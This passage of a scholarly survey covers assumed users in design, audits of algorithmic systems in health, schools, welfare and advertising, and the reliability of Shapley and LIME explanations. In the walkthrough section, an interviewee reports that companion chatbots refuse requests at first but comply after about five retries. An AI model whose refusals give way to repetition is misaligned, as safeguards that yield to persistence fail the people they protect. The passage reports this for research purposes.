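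Rommes, van Oost and Oudshoorn, in *Gender in the Design of the Digital City of Amsterdam*, tried to explain this using the project's archives and interviews with the people behind it. The founders had chosen a menu program because it was easy to use, and they translated most of it into Dutch. But they also wanted to offer everything the Internet could do, so their programmer, Félipe Rodriguez, added about six other packages. As a result, the same key did different things in different parts of the system. Rodriguez thought users should find their own way around, because he had enjoyed discovering the Internet like that. Joost Flint wrote the manual by teaching himself the system and recording what he learned. He assured readers that the basics were easy for anyone who had used a computer before, but in 1994 many people had not.

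Rommes (2000) calls designers' habit of treating themselves as typical users "I-methodology." Designers can do this without being arrogant or indifferent. The Digital City's founders were idealists who cared about access, and their leader, Marleen Stikker, was a woman who had felt out of place among the male science students on earlier networks.

The interviews are good evidence of how the founders' own tastes entered the design, but they don't measure how many women the design put off. Men owned most home computers and already dominated the Internet, and nobody tested a different version of the system, so the design's own effect is unknown. A third of the users had little or no experience of computer networks, so the founders did reach some newcomers. Rommes and colleagues also call learning by trial and error a masculine style, citing research that found it more often among boys than girls.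 Here they assume a user of their own, a woman reluctant to experiment, and they list no interviews with ordinary users that could have tested the idea.

In *Configuring the User as Everybody* (2004), Oudshoorn, Rommes and Marcelle Stienstra later compared the Digital City with New Topia, a commercial service that people used through a television and a telephone line. According to AcaWiki's summary, New Topia's makers also aimed at everyone, did little testing before the launch, and then found that they had mostly attracted young single men without computers. This happened even though New Topia's corporate sponsor had a financial reason to reach more people. Two cases cannot establish a general rule, but they suggest that neither idealism nor the wish for customers is enough to stop designers from aiming at everyone with little testing.

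The habit is also much older than computers. W. Bernard Carlson's *Artifacts and Frames of Meaning* uses company archives to study Thomas Edison's film business, whose managers assumed that audiences were like themselves. They made films about middle-class values while the growing mass audience wanted stars and glamour, and Edison closed the studio in 1918. The company also kept making short films for $1,000 to $5,000 each while rivals spent far more on long ones, so it is hard to say how much misjudging the audience contributed to the failure.

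### The walkthrough method

Woolgar needed a job at the company to see its designers at work. Researchers can study an app without its owner's cooperation by using the walkthrough method, which Ben Light, Jean Burgess and Stefanie Duguay set out in 2018. It begins with the company's own account of the app and then goes through the screens:

1. Vision: read the advertising and the app-store description to see whom the company says the app is for.
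2. Business model: find out what the company charges for and how else it makes money.
3. Rules: read the terms of use, including any age limit and the grounds for closing an account.
4. Registration: open an account and record every question, default setting and list of options.
5. Everyday use: try the main features and note what the app encourages, hides or forbids.
6. Leaving: try to pause the account, delete it and take the data elsewhere.

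The researcher notes each screen's functions, layout, wording and images. *Made, Contested, Invisible* (Bock, 2026) describes a version of this method in which the researcher plays an invented user, or "research persona", and documents how the app responds at each step. Repeating this with a different persona can show how the app personalises what people see.

Companion apps, which offer chatbots for friendship or romance, are a good subject for field studies of the assumed user. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) write in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* that companies in this market advertise emotional connection but disclaim responsibility for emotional outcomes. Replika, one of the best-known apps, sells subscriptions, and companies of this kind reserve features such as better memory or unlimited messages for people who pay. This business model assumes a customer who wants a lasting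 relationship with a chatbot and can afford regular payments. The company can also change the rules on its own, as it did in 2023 when it removed erotic role-play, and users who had built a relationship around it reported grief.

The table applies the remaining steps to an invented companion app.

| Step | What is on the screen | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A box for the date of birth, with no further check | Age: children will give their real age |
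| Registration | Terms of use in 8,000 words of English | Language and literacy: users can read a long legal text in English |
| Everyday use | Messages from the companion on the locked screen | Household: nobody else looks at the phone |
| Everyday use | A voice feature that needs a recent model of phone | Device: users can afford to replace their phones |
| Leaving | A deletion link that arrives by email | Device and literacy: users can still open the email account they signed up with |

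An entry in the last column is an interpretation. The company may know that children lie about their age and choose not to verify it because a stricter test would drive customers away. A walkthrough can show that the check is missing, but finding out why requires documents or interviews.

The method is better at testing claims about what an app does. One of Eom and colleagues' interviewees said many services refuse a request at first but fulfil it after the user presses "retry" about five times. A researcher could check this by making the same request repeatedly and recording every answer.

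### Calculated publics

Platforms also describe their users to one another. The communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie called the groups they describe "calculated publics" in a 2014 essay, *The Relevance of Algorithms*. The word "trending" suggests that the public is talking about something, and "people like you" invites a reader to identify with a group of strangers. The company chooses how to calculate the group, and outsiders usually cannot find out who is in it.

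Suppose posts about a football final rise from 100,000 to 120,000 in one day, while posts about a factory closure rise from 200 to 4,000. A platform that ranks topics by total posts would put football first, but one that ranks them by percentage growth would put the closure first, because posts about it have multiplied by 20 and posts about football by only 1.2. The platform could call either list "trending", but each would give users a different idea of what everyone else cares about.

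Both lists could be accurate. Gillespie asks who has the power to define the public, and what happens when people act on that definition. Users who see the factory closure on the list may start posting about it, which keeps it there. Kitchin and Lauriault described a similar loop in official statistics, where a classification helps to produce the group it names. Experiments would be needed to measure how often this happens with trending topics, since the label alone does not show that anyone changed their behaviour.

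### What companion users say about the companies

In November 2025 Eom and colleagues interviewed 20 adults who had used AI companions for between four months and five years. They recruited the participants through eight Reddit forums and did not pay them. Some used dedicated companion apps, and others had formed attachments to general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which were not designed mainly for companionship. In Akrich's terms, this second group had departed from the script.

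Several interviewees felt that a company had taken them for the wrong kind of user. One was using Nomi.AI to work through emotions when the companion developed a sexual fetish. The interviewee tried for two or three weeks to stop it, then deleted the companion. The same interviewee said that when people raised such problems on forums, the lead developer suggested they had prompted the behaviour or wanted it. Another person described a safety system taking over a conversation, changing its tone and displaying a blue badge. This person felt stigmatised "just for having a feeling". A third preferred the fixed disclaimers in Google's Gemini, which gave a warning without altering the conversation.

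Warnings are also based on the assumption that people who understand a risk will avoid it. Many of the interviewees understood the risks well. They described themselves as dependent, or complained that their companions flattered them, but carried on because they valued the relationship. This is a reason to doubt that information alone will protect such people, but it does not show how often warnings work, because anyone who had heeded a warning and quit was unlikely to be in these forums.

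Eom and colleagues conclude that the companies control the relationship while users bear the consequences when it changes. The interviews support the claim about consequences better than the claim about control. Users know whether a change felt like a punishment, but they can only guess why the company made it. When OpenAI retired its GPT-4o model, for example, one interviewee suspected that the company was cutting costs and presenting this as concern for users. OpenAI said it was consolidating its products and improving customisation. Deciding between these accounts would require evidence from inside the company.

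Developers sometimes state their assumptions in writing. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks the model to treat a user by default as a fairly trustworthy adult member of the public. This default is sensible for a system that cannot see who is typing, and stating it lets outsiders object. It does not fit a child who does not mention her age, or a nurse who needs more detail than the general public but does not mention her job. The document allows exceptions when the context suggests them, so much depends on what the model infers about the person, which readers cannot learn from the document.

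### Getting inside

Private companies often refuse to give researchers access. *In/visibilities in Data Studies*, by Fahimi, Falk and colleagues, includes an account by Itzelle Medina Perea, who tried to trace how British patient data reached universities and drug companies. University staff agreed to interviews, but she repeatedly failed to get access to the private firms and had to limit her study to universities. Published fieldwork therefore mostly covers organisations that were willing to be studied, which may differ from the rest.

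When researchers do gain access, they can find assumptions that staff have stopped noticing. Fahimi and two co-authors studied a European credit agency whose database held each person's name, address, date of birth and gender. Staff could correct everything except the gender, so the database worked only for people whose gender had been entered correctly and never legally changed. For decades nobody at the agency treated this as a problem. Then a new law introduced a third gender option, and staff began adding written comments to the affected records. The scoring program could not read the comments and kept using the original entries until the agency installed a new system.

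This case shows how an assumption survived an attempt to fix it, but not how many people had a wrong entry or whether the error changed anyone's credit score. To find out, researchers would need the agency's records and a way to compare scores before and after a correction. Hyysalo, Pollock and Williams criticise "snap shot" studies of technology for a related reason, and recommend linking a series of studies of the same technology. Such a series could have followed Woolgar's computer from the trials into classrooms, where teachers might have confirmed or overturned the company's idea of them.

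### The designers' reply

Designers can reply that every product has to assume some user, since a menu has to be in some language and a wire has to have some length. An employee of the company Woolgar studied pointed out that specifying a computer for secondary-school teachers would have been easy, but the company needed one that would suit all its customers well enough. Bischof and Jarke criticise designers in *Configuring the older adult* for relying on stereotypes of old people, but they also quote researchers who grant that defining a user can help clarify what a technology is for.

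The reply is right, so to establish a fault, critics who find an assumed user must also show that the assumption was wrong or that it caused a problem the designers could reasonably have avoided. The lighting kit's short wires are easy to defend because longer ones would have wasted power. Its nonstandard plugs are harder to defend because they stopped people from choosing a longer wire and accepting the loss of power. But standard plugs would have made damage more likely, and whether that risk was worth taking depends on how often people would have broken the kits, which Akrich did not measure.

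Designers who say their system is for everybody still choose which users it suits. If the Digital City's founders had said at the start that their system suited people with some computer experience, the city council, which subsidised it, could have asked for a simpler version or paid for lessons. Wider testing would also have helped, provided that the testers found people unlike themselves. In some cases designers can assume less. The credit agency did not need to know how many people would ever correct their gender entry before making it editable.

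## Audits of systems in use

Fieldwork could not show whether the credit agency's wrong gender entries changed anyone's score, but an audit could. The auditor collects real cases or runs test cases through the system, compares the results for different groups, and tries to trace any gap to a design choice. Tracing a gap is usually harder than finding it, because the auditor must know what the developers trained the system to predict and how that differs from what its owner wants.

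### Cost in place of need

American health systems buy software that selects patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one such program, which was widely used, with records from one large hospital covering about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients. It compared patients' risk scores with their actual health and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses.

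The developers had trained the program to predict the cost of care as a proxy for need. Suppose Ann, who is White, has three chronic illnesses and sees her doctors regularly, at a cost of $2,000 a year per illness. Beth, who is Black, has five, but she finds it harder to get appointments, so her care costs only $1,200 a year per illness. Each woman's care costs $6,000 a year. A program that predicts cost perfectly will give them the same score, although Beth has two more illnesses. It will also rank a White patient with four illnesses, whose care costs $8,000, above Beth. An auditor who checked only whether the program predicted costs accurately for both races would find nothing wrong.

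Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The count of illnesses is imperfect because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses, but this would tend to make the gap look smaller. The researchers also found more signs of uncontrolled illness in Black patients' test results.

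The manufacturer confirmed the finding in its own national data and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. In a test, the new version reduced the excess of illnesses among Black patients by 84 percent. The test used existing records, so it does not show how many hospitals adopted the change or whether patients became healthier.

### Predicting which students will fail

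Many colleges use predictions of student success to decide whom to admit or support. Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2023), in *Inside the Black Box*, tested how the errors in such predictions differ by racial group. They built their models from a national survey that had followed American students since 2002, because they did not have access to a college's working system. The models used 27 common predictors, including grades and family circumstances, to predict who would complete a bachelor's degree. The table shows the results for one type of model, a random forest. Its last column is calculated from the others.

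| | Completed a degree | Completers predicted to fail | Non-completers predicted to succeed | Correct predictions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 73% | 6% | 73% | 76% |
| White | 72% | 12% | 65% | 73% |
| Hispanic | 63% | 21% | 28% | 76% |
| Black | 56% | 19% | 33% | 75% |

Gándara and colleagues conclude that the models make more errors for Black and Hispanic students. The last column does not support this for the random forest, which was about equally accurate for every group. But the type of error differed by group. The model more often wrongly predicted that Black and Hispanic students who went on to graduate would not, and it far more often wrongly predicted graduation for White and Asian students who did not graduate.

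Gándara and colleagues acknowledge that the harm therefore depends on how a college uses the prediction. A college that used the model in admissions would turn away capable Black and Hispanic applicants. If it used the model to offer tutoring, those students would get more help than they needed, and many struggling White students would get none. The researchers also tried four standard methods of reducing the disparities. Building a fairness rule into the model's training worked better than adjusting the data beforehand, but no method removed the disparities completely.

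Wisconsin used its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. The system drew on more than 40 facts about each middle-school pupil, including race and family income, and labelled the pupil's risk of not finishing high school on time as low, moderate or high. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) obtained the state's data and compared the labels of about 215,000 pupils with whether they graduated on time, in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. Nearly 97 percent of the low-risk group did, compared with 83 percent of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70 percent of the high-risk group.

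Wisconsin's dropout prediction system clearly sorted pupils by risk, but The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) reported that it was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a pupil would not graduate. Its label was therefore useful for ranking pupils but misleading as a forecast about any one of them. A group in which 30 percent fail to graduate is at much higher risk than one in which 3 percent do, but most of its members will still graduate.

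Perdomo and colleagues also found that the scores ranked equally vulnerable pupils differently by race. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80 percent, the predicted chance was about 35 percent for White pupils and about 60 percent for non-White pupils. A school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the White pupils first.

To test whether the labels helped pupils, the researchers compared those just either side of the cutoff between moderate and high risk. These pupils were almost identical, but the state advised schools to prioritise the high-risk ones. The high-risk label appeared to raise the chance of graduating by about 5 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −2 to 12. The Markup summarised this as no effect, which is too strong, because the data are compatible with anything from slight harm to a large benefit. The comparison is also weak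 evidence about pupils far from the cutoff. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores, so it is hard to tell whether the labels didn't prompt schools to help or the help they gave was ineffective.

### Risk in the student or in the school

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, spending and average test scores. They used each model to select the 11 percent of pupils with the highest predicted risk from a test group of about 40,000. On average, 61 percent of the pupils selected with the full model graduated, compared with 68 percent of those selected with the school model. If help raised any pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage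 points, giving it to either group of 4,400 pupils would produce about 220 extra graduates.

This argument assumes that help works equally well for both sets of pupils, which nobody has tested. The school model also misses struggling pupils in successful schools. About 10 percent of the test group were outside its high-risk set, even though the full model gave them less than a 90 percent chance of graduating. Still, five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts, and school-level scores can lead officials to remedies, such as smaller classes, that a list of pupils would not.

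The state could thus have used the data to attribute risk to schools, but it built a system that attributed risk to pupils. Budget cuts partly explain this choice. In 2011 the education department asked for $20 million to send directly to struggling districts. The governor cut that money along with nearly $800 million of other school funding, and the department turned to prediction. It then asked about pupils instead of schools, a shift much like the one between Castillo and Gillborn's two wordings of the question about expulsions.

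*Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that dropout prediction reproduces structural injustice no matter how accurate it is, partly by stigmatising the "dropout". Pupils who spoke to The Markup also found the labels discouraging, though interviews cannot show how often a label changed a pupil's prospects. The department's spokesperson defended the system on structural grounds, saying that the department needed such tools because the education system was systemically racist. Both sides could therefore accept QuantCrit's first principle and still disagree about whether to score pupils.

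In October 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores from its website for schools. In a letter to districts, the department called this a pause to explore tools that met current needs, and did not mention race or accuracy.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

With the help of an algorithm, Dutch authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how Amsterdam tried to avoid such problems when it developed Smart Check, a model that would decide which welfare applications to investigate. The journalists used a public records request to obtain several versions of the model and results from real applications.

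Amsterdam took more precautions than most. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, limited it to 15 characteristics, and left out gender, nationality, age and postal codes. It defined fairness as wrongly flagging people from different groups at similar rates. It also tested its own caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before replacing people with software. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups (*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*).

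The first version of Smart Check, trained on 3,400 past investigations, was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. This happened even though the model did not use nationality as an input. The caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged Dutch people and women.

The city responded by reweighting the training data. Suppose investigators had found errors in 60 of 100 non-Western applications and 40 of 100 Western ones. If nationality made no difference, each group would be expected to have 50. The usual method therefore counts each non-Western application with an error as 50/60, or 0.83, of a case and each Western one as 50/40, or 1.25. It adjusts the error-free applications the other way, so the model learns from data in which both groups have the same error rate. In Amsterdam's tests, this removed the difference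 between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

The improvement did not last in the 2023 pilot, when the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through Smart Check while caseworkers reviewed the same ones. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that needed a closer look. It now wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. One possible reason is that the model was trained on applications already selected for investigation, whereas the pilot included ordinary ones. Small numbers may also have contributed. The city stopped the pilot that November, after spending roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

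In March 2022, the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents welfare recipients, had asked the city to stop. Its members had persuaded officials to drop age and several other variables, but they objected to the project itself. They wrote that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate and affected citizens' fundamental rights. At that rate, the pilot's 1,600 applications would have included about 48 fraudulent ones. The council's objection would have applied even if the model had passed every fairness test. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) takes a similar view of government profiling and calls it a smokescreen for structural discrimination.

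Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, replies that the city merely returned to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. He is right that stopping a biased model does not make the alternative fair. But the council had always said that the existing process was discriminatory too, and some members wanted the city to address low benefits and burdensome paperwork instead.

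The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check lists the system as out of use, but still gives as advantages that the model treats groups more equally than staff do and selects applications better. The pilot contradicted both claims. A resident who relied on the entry would not learn why the city abandoned the system.

### Who sees an advertisement

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, but the platform decides which members of that audience see the ad. It runs an automatic auction for each viewing, based partly on the advertiser's bid and partly on a prediction of how relevant the ad is to the viewer. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of this prediction by buying ads. They gave competing ads the same target audience and budget and changed only the content. In the most extreme cases,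 the people shown ads for supermarket cashier jobs were 85 percent female, and those shown ads for taxi jobs were 75 percent Black.

Facebook reported the sex and location of viewers but not their race. The researchers therefore used North Carolina's voter records, which include race, to build audiences of Black voters in some regions and White voters in others, so that a viewer's location indicated their race. They repeated the test with the regions swapped to rule out differences between places as an explanation.

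In one experiment, the researchers made the pictures in ads almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank space while software could still read the image. Facebook delivered these ads to nearly the same skewed audiences as the visible versions. Users could not have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so the platform's own analysis of the images must have contributed to the skew.

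In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) controlled for differences in qualifications between men and women. They paired ads for jobs that had the same requirements but employed different proportions of men and women, such as delivery driving for Domino's and for Instacart. Facebook still skewed ad delivery by sex, in line with who already did each job. They did not find this skew on LinkedIn, which suggests that it is avoidable.

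In June 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, settled a housing discrimination case with the United States Department of Justice. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to change how it delivered housing ads, under court oversight until June 2026. The new system compares the sex and estimated race of the people who have seen an ad with those of the people eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to reduce the difference. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the difference within 10 percent for 91.7 percent of covered housing ads by sex and for 81 percent by estimated race.

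Imana and colleagues (2025) audited the result in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. The new system reduced the differences, but it also raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. They also criticised the settlement for counting views instead of people. If 50 women each see an ad for a flat ten times and 500 men each see it once, both groups have 500 views, although ten times as many men have seen the ad. The terms would also let Meta narrow a gap, and so meet its legal target, by showing an ad to fewer people in the better-served group, which would not improve anyone's chance of finding housing.

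### Audits by users

Everyday users of a system sometimes notice problems that professional auditors have missed. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how Twitter users investigated the program that cropped pictures in their feeds. One user posted a picture of himself with a Black colleague, and the program cropped the colleague out. Others tried their own pictures, compared results and proposed explanations. Twitter had tested the program for bias before releasing it, but had not anticipated how people would use it.

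Shen and colleagues argue that everyday users bring knowledge an audit team may lack. For example, one company spent months removing racial and gender bias from its image-captioning software. After the release, it learned that the software labeled mosques and synagogues as "churches", an error nobody on the team had thought to check for.

Users' examples are a less reliable measure of how common a problem is, because people share striking failures more readily than ordinary results. When Twitter later tested its image-cropping program systematically, it found that the program modestly favoured White people over Black people and favoured women over men somewhat more strongly. Some users had reported that the program cropped out women's heads, and their pictures were real but did not establish the overall pattern.

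### Categories, access and reasons

None of the main audits described here uses the label "critical data studies" or "QuantCrit". The health and advertising audits come from medicine, economics and computer science, and the Amsterdam investigation is journalism. Gándara and colleagues come closest to QuantCrit. They treat racial gaps as effects of structural racism, report results for each group separately and cite a paper from the special issue that launched the field. Perdomo and colleagues do not use QuantCrit theory, but many QuantCrit authors would welcome their conclusion about schools and segregation.

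The audits mostly use the official categories that critics question. Perdomo and colleagues compare "White" with "non-White" pupils, so their audit cannot show whether the scores ranked Black pupils differently from Asian pupils. An auditor comparing thousands of people has little choice but to use the labels in the records, and the gaps found this way are still real.

Access also determines what an audit can explain. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the racial gap to the algorithm's use of cost because they had the scores, the bills and the medical records. Advertising researchers can vary an ad and see who is shown it, but they cannot inspect the predictions the platform uses to deliver it.

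Even full access to a model seldom reveals why its developers built it as they did. The health audit showed that cost was the wrong target, but not whether the developers had considered illness and rejected it. In Wisconsin, the evidence for the likely motive came from budget history, which testing the model would not have uncovered.

### When organisations withdraw a system

Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 systems that critics wanted withdrawn. Organisations had abandoned 24 of them, usually by choice and not under a legal order. This is not a success rate, because the researchers chose well-documented cases, and public records may omit motives such as cost. But the cases suggest what makes withdrawal more likely:

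- Awareness. Consumer products fell faster than systems governments used on people who did not know about them.
- Evidence. Large audits were very effective, but critics often could not get the access to run one.
- Publicity. Oregon dropped a child-welfare tool about two weeks after a news agency reported on it, following years of development.
- Dependence. Organisations gave up a stand-alone chatbot more easily than a program on which a whole benefits process relied.

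Court cases could force a system's unwilling owner to act, but they took years. Lawyers for people receiving home care in Idaho spent 2,000 hours, and more than $40,000 on experts, to win a settlement.

The pattern fits the systems in Wisconsin and Amsterdam reasonably well. Both attracted criticism, and schools and caseworkers could work without them. Meta and the maker of the health program had products that were central to their business, and they changed them instead of abandoning them. Changing a system makes sense when the problem is a badly chosen proxy, but it would not have satisfied Amsterdam's Participation Council, which objected to scoring applicants at all.

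Withdrawing a system also does little for the people it has already harmed. Johnson and colleagues found that most owners did not revisit past decisions. British exam boards were an exception. In 2020, they replaced grades assigned by an algorithm with teachers' assessments. In Arkansas, three people won a $460,000 settlement after an algorithm cut their home care, but hundreds of others with similar cuts received nothing.

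## Computational tests of explanation methods

Organisations often have to explain the decisions of the systems they use. If a model is too complex to read directly, they usually run a second program that works out an explanation from the model's inputs and outputs. These programs have their own built-in assumptions, which researchers can test by changing the explanation method, or the people it covers, while keeping the model the same.

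### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for a model's output. The best-known kind uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Here the inputs are the members and the model's output is the winnings.

Imagine revealing an applicant's details to a lender's model one at a time, in random order. Until the program reveals a detail, it fills the gap with values from a set of other people, called the background. The Shapley value of the applicant's income is the average change in the output at the moment the program reveals it, over all possible orders. In symbols, the share of input i is

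φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where d is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest come from the background. The fraction is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before i. All the shares together add up to the applicant's output minus the average output for the background.

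The formula becomes very simple for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the inputs are independent of one another, revealing one changes the output by the same amount in any order:

φᵢ = wᵢ × (applicant's value − background average)

Suppose a lender's model gives 0.5 points for each year of credit history and 0.1 points for each $1,000 of income. An applicant has six years of history and earns $40,000. The table shows explanations of her score against two backgrounds.

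| | Applicant | Population average | Share | Average for recent immigrants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 6 years | 10 years | −2 | 4 years | +1 |
| Income | $40,000 | $50,000 | −1 | $35,000 | +0.5 |
| Score | 7 | 10 | −3 | 5.5 | +1.5 |

The model and the applicant are the same in both cases, but her credit history counts against her in one explanation and in her favour in the other. Both calculations are correct. The background has the same role as the reference category in a regression.

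Using the population as the background makes an immigrant's short credit history look like a personal failing. Using other immigrants avoids this, but it hides the fact that immigrants score 4.5 points below the population on average, and that three of those points come from credit history. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proposes a way to automatically pick a cluster of similar cases as the background. That can make an explanation more relevant, but it may also leave out a disadvantage the whole cluster shares.

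Some programs replace the background with a single baseline case in which every input is zero. Suppose the lender's model also took a point off for women, and the programmer had coded men as 0 and women as 1. A man's sex would always get a share of zero and a woman's would get −1. If the codes were reversed, women would get zero and men +1. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) uses a model that includes height, weight and gender to show that an average baseline removes this dependence on coding. Somebody still has to decide whom to average, however, and the paper notes that a neutral baseline may not exist.

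### Four methods and one job applicant

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, showed how much methods can disagree even when they all use exact Shapley values. They imagined a moving company that knows only whether each applicant is male and whether the applicant lifts well. In its data, 50 percent of applicants are men who lift well, 40 percent are men who don't, and 10 percent are women who don't. One model recommends every man, and another recommends only men who lift well. The table shows how four methods explain a score of 1, meaning "hire", for a man who lifts well.

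| Method | Source of the missing values | Model that hires all men: sex, lifting | Model that hires men who lift well: sex, lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, as first defined | People who match the details already revealed | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.028, 0.472 |
| KernelSHAP | Everyone in the data | 0.10, 0 | 0.050, 0.450 |
| QII | Everyone, drawing each input separately | 0.10, 0 | 0.075, 0.475 |
| IME | All possible values, equally often | 0.50, 0 | 0.375, 0.375 |

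The first model does not use lifting, yet SHAP gives lifting half the credit. Every good lifter in the data is a man, so revealing that someone lifts well also reveals his sex. An auditor who relied on this explanation would think that a company hiring purely by sex gave strength equal weight.

The second model requires both qualities, but three of the methods assign sex only 6 to 14 percent of the credit. Nine-tenths of the people in the data are men, so when these methods fill in a missing sex from the data, they usually fill in "male" and the result doesn't change. A requirement that nearly everyone in the data meets will look unimportant. KernelSHAP would assign −0.7 to sex and +0.2 to lifting if it were applied to the rejection of a woman who lifted well. An auditor who read only the explanations for successful men could therefore miss a rule that excludes every woman.

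Averaging over the background can also hide large effects. Merrick and Taly used KernelSHAP to explain a forecast of 210 bicycle rentals in a particular hour. The time of day received a share of only 3 rentals, because large positive and negative shares cancelled out. When Merrick and Taly compared that hour with others one at a time, the time of day had the largest share in over 60 percent of the comparisons.

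Some disagreement between explanations is noise. Most programs use only a sample of the background data and the feature orders. With 100 background hours, the 95 percent interval for the time of day ran from −36 to 15 rentals, compared with 0 to 5.1 with the full test set. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) distinguishes several such sources of variation, including model training. More samples would reduce the sampling noise, but they would not reconcile two explanations that use different backgrounds, because the two measure different quantities.

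Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions of the Shapley value on five datasets, including real financial transactions that fraud analysts review. The versions fell into families. The two that filled in missing values from the data without matching them to the applicant largely agreed with each other, while the version with a baseline of zeros ranked the inputs differently. No version was best on every computational test, and none made analysts' decisions measurably more accurate.

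The researchers attribute the differences to the definitions, not to the fast approximation they used for all eight versions. This is convincing for most versions, but some of the disagreement involving two of them may be approximation error. The approximation identified the same top input as a slower, more accurate calculation only 63 percent of the time for the version that fills gaps with matching people, and only 53 percent of the time for one based on counterfactual cases.

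### Fidelity for whom

Another way to explain a complex model is to fit a simple one that imitates it. Fidelity measures how often the two models give the same output, not whether that output is correct.

An average can hide poor fidelity for a small group. If an explanation agrees with the model for 95 percent of 900 people and 65 percent of another 100, it agrees in 920 of 1,000 cases, or 92 percent. A developer who checked only the total would not know that the explanation disagreed with the model for about a third of the smaller group.

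In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for such gaps in four well-known datasets. They trained a neural network and a simpler logistic regression on each, then explained both with four methods. One method, LIME, varies the details of a single case, records how the model responds and fits a linear model to the results. The table shows how far LIME's fidelity for the worst-served group fell below its average, in percentage points.

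| Prediction | Records | Groups compared | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | Two sexes | 6.9 | 0.8 |
| Passing the bar exam | 20,427 | Five races | 21.4 | 2.0 |
| Death in intensive care | 21,139 | Two sexes | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Reoffending | 6,150 | Two races | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The gaps were large in two datasets and small in the others. They were also smaller for logistic regression, probably because LIME's linear explanations suit it better.

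SHAP had no gap when it used every input, because its shares add up exactly to the model's output. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to fewer inputs, as people often do to keep explanations short. In the loan example, both explanations reproduce the applicant's score perfectly but disagree about whether her credit history helped, so a fidelity test is not enough.

In medicine, the groups most exposed to discriminatory predictions can also get the least reliable explanations, which *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes as a "double jeopardy". But Balagopalan and colleagues found that the worst-served group was not always the minority. In the income data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between the sexes. The worse-served sex was only 6.9 points below average, so it must have made up about two-thirds of the people. Men make up that share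 of the dataset, so they were the worse-served group.

High fidelity can also be trivial. If a model refuses 98 percent of a group, an explanation that always predicts refusal matches the model 98 percent of the time but gives no useful information. In one experiment, the researchers removed every input related to race from the bar exam data. The model then made the same prediction for everyone, and the gaps in fidelity disappeared.

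Unequal errors matter especially when an auditor uses the simple model to judge whether the complex one is fair. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that

gap in the explanation − gap in the model = average error for group 1 − average error for group 2

Here a gap is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions, and an error is the explanation's prediction minus the model's. Suppose a model approves 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women, while the explanation, a simple imitation of the model, approves 55 percent of men and 50 percent of women. The average errors are −5 points for men and +10 for women, which shrink the gap from 20 points to 5. An auditor who examined only the explanation would miss three-quarters of the gap.

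When LIME explained neural networks, giving extra weight to the cases it had got wrong reduced the gaps in three of the four datasets. Balancing the groups in another method's training data did not help consistently. Gaps remained even when the researchers trained the underlying models to treat groups more equally.

### Gaps in explanations of text

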